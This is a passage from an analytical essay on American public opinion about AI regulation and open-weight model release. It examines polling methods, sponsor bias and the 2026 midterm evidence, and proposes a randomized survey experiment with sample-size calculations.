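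Fathom found that child safety was the public's top priority, at 90%, but that people were split between requiring verification before launch and allowing faster deployment with monitoring afterwards. So even on the issue they cared about most, many would accept a product before it was proven safe, as long as it was monitored. Presumably few of them were thinking of open weights, because a developer can't monitor copies on other people's machines.

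Dreksler and colleagues find the same general pattern across the wider literature. Americans support nearly every form of AI regulation pollsters have described, but they support "careful management" more than they support government regulation. Support for regulating particular uses often falls below half, with many people undecided. Pollsters rarely tell respondents what a policy would cost or whether it would work. The polls are dependable evidence that most Americans favor regulating AI, but not of how large that majority is.

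### Who answers and who asks

Nearly all the polls on open release and safety conditions used opt-in panels, which have known faults. In *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* (2023), Andrew Mercer and Arnold Lau of the Pew Research Center checked several panels against official figures on topics such as smoking and household size. The opt-in samples were off by about 6 percentage points on average, compared with less than 3 for the probability panels.

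Some of that error comes from people who click through surveys for the reward. According to Dreksler and colleagues, Pew found that between 4% and 7% of respondents from opt-in sources give bogus answers, which lean towards yes. These answers distort small percentages more than large ones. If 5% of a sample says yes to everything, a true 88% becomes 89%, but a true 10.5% becomes 15%. Bogus answers would therefore have made open release look more popular than it was in AIPI's May 2024 poll, so they are a poor explanation for why it lost.

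Pollsters try to screen out respondents who answer carelessly or untruthfully. The Program for Public Consultation removed people who rushed through the questionnaire and people who claimed to have won an Olympic gold medal or obtained a submarine licence in the past week.

The published margin of error covers none of this. The Maryland researchers calculated theirs as

√((1 + variance of the weights)/n),

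which gives 3 points for their 1,202 respondents. The formula takes account of chance and of uneven weighting. It contains nothing about the 92% of people who received an invitation and did not complete the survey, who might have different views on AI.

Two polls from 2023 suggest how large the hidden errors can be. In January, Monmouth University found 55% in favour of a federal agency to regulate AI as the FDA regulates drugs, and 41% opposed. In April, Rethink Priorities used almost the same wording and found 70% in favour and 21% opposed. Both polls found majority support, but among people who took a side, support differed by about 20 points, several times what the margins of error would allow. The difference could be due to the samples, changes in the news, or Rethink Priorities having just asked about an AI pause.

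Sponsors are another source of error. Dreksler and colleagues note that industry-funded medical studies more often reach conclusions that suit the industry, and warn that poll sponsors can also highlight favourable results or leave others unpublished. They report that 65% of voters in a July 2023 AIPI poll wanted AI models to be shown to be safe before release, but advise readers to study the arguments in the question before relying on the figure.

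Advocacy groups publish their question wording, which is a good defence of their polls. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026) sets out its sample of 1,004 likely voters, weighting, margin of error of 4.7 points and questions over 16 pages. AIPI's toplines do the same, and most criticisms of its open-source question are possible only because anyone can read it. Academics often disclose less. In the mostly academic database that Dreksler and colleagues used, only 17% of publications provided their raw data.

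Readers can spot slanted language in a poll's published questions, but even the full wording doesn't show them what the sponsor chose to leave out. A group that favours caution has little reason to ask whether a town's hospital should be free to run its own model, and a chip-maker has little reason to mention bioweapons.

Comparing polls from sponsors with different interests helps correct for sponsor bias, and this works well for regulation in general. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), which is part of a university and has no product or campaign to promote, found that 65% of Americans, including majorities in both parties, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Gallup, Quinnipiac and the Maryland researchers also found large majorities for safety rules. The same comparison is impossible for open release because a single group sponsored both questions that asked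 about it directly.

### Direction, strength and priority

AIPI's two direct questions on open release recorded only which side respondents favoured, not how much they cared about the issue or whether it would affect their vote. A majority can favour a policy without caring much about it, and even people who care may not vote on it.

The Maryland survey also measured how strongly people felt about testing by asking them, before their final verdict, to rate the proposal from 0 to 10, with 5 labelled "just tolerable". Seventy percent gave it 6 or more, 15% gave it exactly 5 and 15% gave it less. Since 79% then favoured it, at least 9 points of that support came from people who had rated it no better than tolerable. Among independents, 63% favoured it, and at least 11 points of that support came from such people. These shares are small, so most of the support for testing seems to be enthusiastic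 or close to it.

Public support for the values behind openness may be weak. Fathom found that Americans broadly agreed that AI's benefits should be shared, but only 40% thought cheaper AI for schools and non-profits was very important, and only 36% said so of public AI infrastructure. Fathom describes support for equal access as "wide but shallow". Supporters of open release rely heavily on equal access when they say openness democratises AI. If people don't feel strongly about it, a single alarming sentence about weapons will usually outweigh it.

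In 2023, AI Impacts reported that fewer than 1% of Americans called AI the most important political issue, and Rethink Priorities estimated that 72% worried little or not at all in daily life about its effects. Those figures are three years old, and the November 2026 midterm elections give a better idea of how much of a priority AI is for Americans now.

The evidence from the elections conflicts. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judged that AI played a role but did not seem to have decided people's votes, except in some local races and ballot measures. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech*, however, attributed the Democrats' victories partly to voters' anxiety about AI and technology. In an NBC exit poll that Gage (2026) cites in *The AI factions*, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their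 vote.

The exit poll's 56% is good evidence that AI is no longer an obscure issue but weak evidence that it changed many votes, so Hashim's judgment and the poll can both be right. A voter can have half a dozen major factors, and most people who counted AI among theirs would probably have chosen the same party without it. An issue decides a vote only if it changes which candidate a person picks or whether they turn out at all. The poll also grouped AI with data centres, and people are more likely to say an issue mattered when the question names it.

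Data centres are the exception, because people have acted on their opinions about them. Gage counts 41 local ballot measures on data centres in ten states, of which 40 went against the industry. Those voters were deciding on a building that might go up nearby and raise their electricity bills. Nobody has had the chance to vote on model weights, and a downloaded file doesn't affect a particular neighbourhood the way a data centre does. Even a large majority against open release might therefore never affect how people vote, unless some disaster made the danger as concrete.

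### A better test

One experiment could settle several of these doubts. It should ask about a specific policy, such as whether the law should let companies publish their most capable models for anyone to download, and offer everyone a "not sure" option. The experiment would vary four features, with one of two versions of each chosen at random for each respondent.

| Feature | Version A | Version B |
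|---|---|---|
| Definition | The code is public, and anyone can use and alter it | Anyone can download a copy and change it, and the developer can never take it back |
| Named harm | Criminals could misuse the model | Criminals could use the model to make a biological weapon |
| Named benefit | A few companies would no longer control AI | A local hospital could run the model itself and keep patients' records private |
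| Middle option | None | Allow publication only after an independent test finds no serious danger |

Four features with two versions each make 16 different questions. Testing them doesn't require an enormous sample, because every respondent counts towards all four comparisons. For example, half the sample sees each definition, and the other three features are balanced across the two halves.

To compare two groups, the number of people needed in each is

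n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares saying no in the two groups. The value of z₁ limits false alarms, and z₂ sets the chance of noticing a real difference. The usual choices are 1.96, for a 5% risk of a false alarm, and 0.84, for an 80% chance of success. If the harm makes the difference between 56% and 46% saying no, then

n = 7.84 × 0.495/0.01 ≈ 388,

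or 776 people in total.

Running four comparisons makes a false positive more likely, so the standard precaution, which Zhang and Dafoe also used, is to divide the 5% risk by the number of tests. This raises z₁ to 2.50 and the total sample to about 1,100. Weighting the sample to match the population raises the total further, to about 1,650 with moderate weights that lose a third of the information and to nearly 2,900 with weights as heavy as those in AIPI's May 2024 poll. Detecting whether one feature changes the effect of another, such as whether the hospital matters more when the question includes biological weapons, would take about four times as many people. So would detecting a 10-point difference within a group that makes up a quarter of the sample.

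The middle option should be analyzed separately because it can draw people who would otherwise answer yes, no or "not sure". The fall in outright opposition can be used to estimate how many opponents of immediate release could accept it after a test. If 56% said no without the option and 30% said no with it, that group would be about 26% of the public. They would be in the same position as Ruth, the voter who wants powerful models tested and then published.

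Two additions to the survey would deal with non-attitudes, the answers people give without having a real opinion. Researchers could follow the question by asking whether a developer can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded, which would show who had understood the question. They could also ask the same people the same version again a month later. If 80% of those who took a side both times chose the same one, Converse's formula would put the share with firm views at 60%. If only 65% did, the estimate would be 30%.

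Jones pays 30 cents for a survey of about two minutes, plus a third in fees. At that rate, 1,650 interviews would cost about $660, and repeating them all would double the cost. His respondents come from an opt-in platform, which makes the overall percentages less trustworthy. A probability panel would cost far more, but random assignment would make the comparison between versions fair in either sample.
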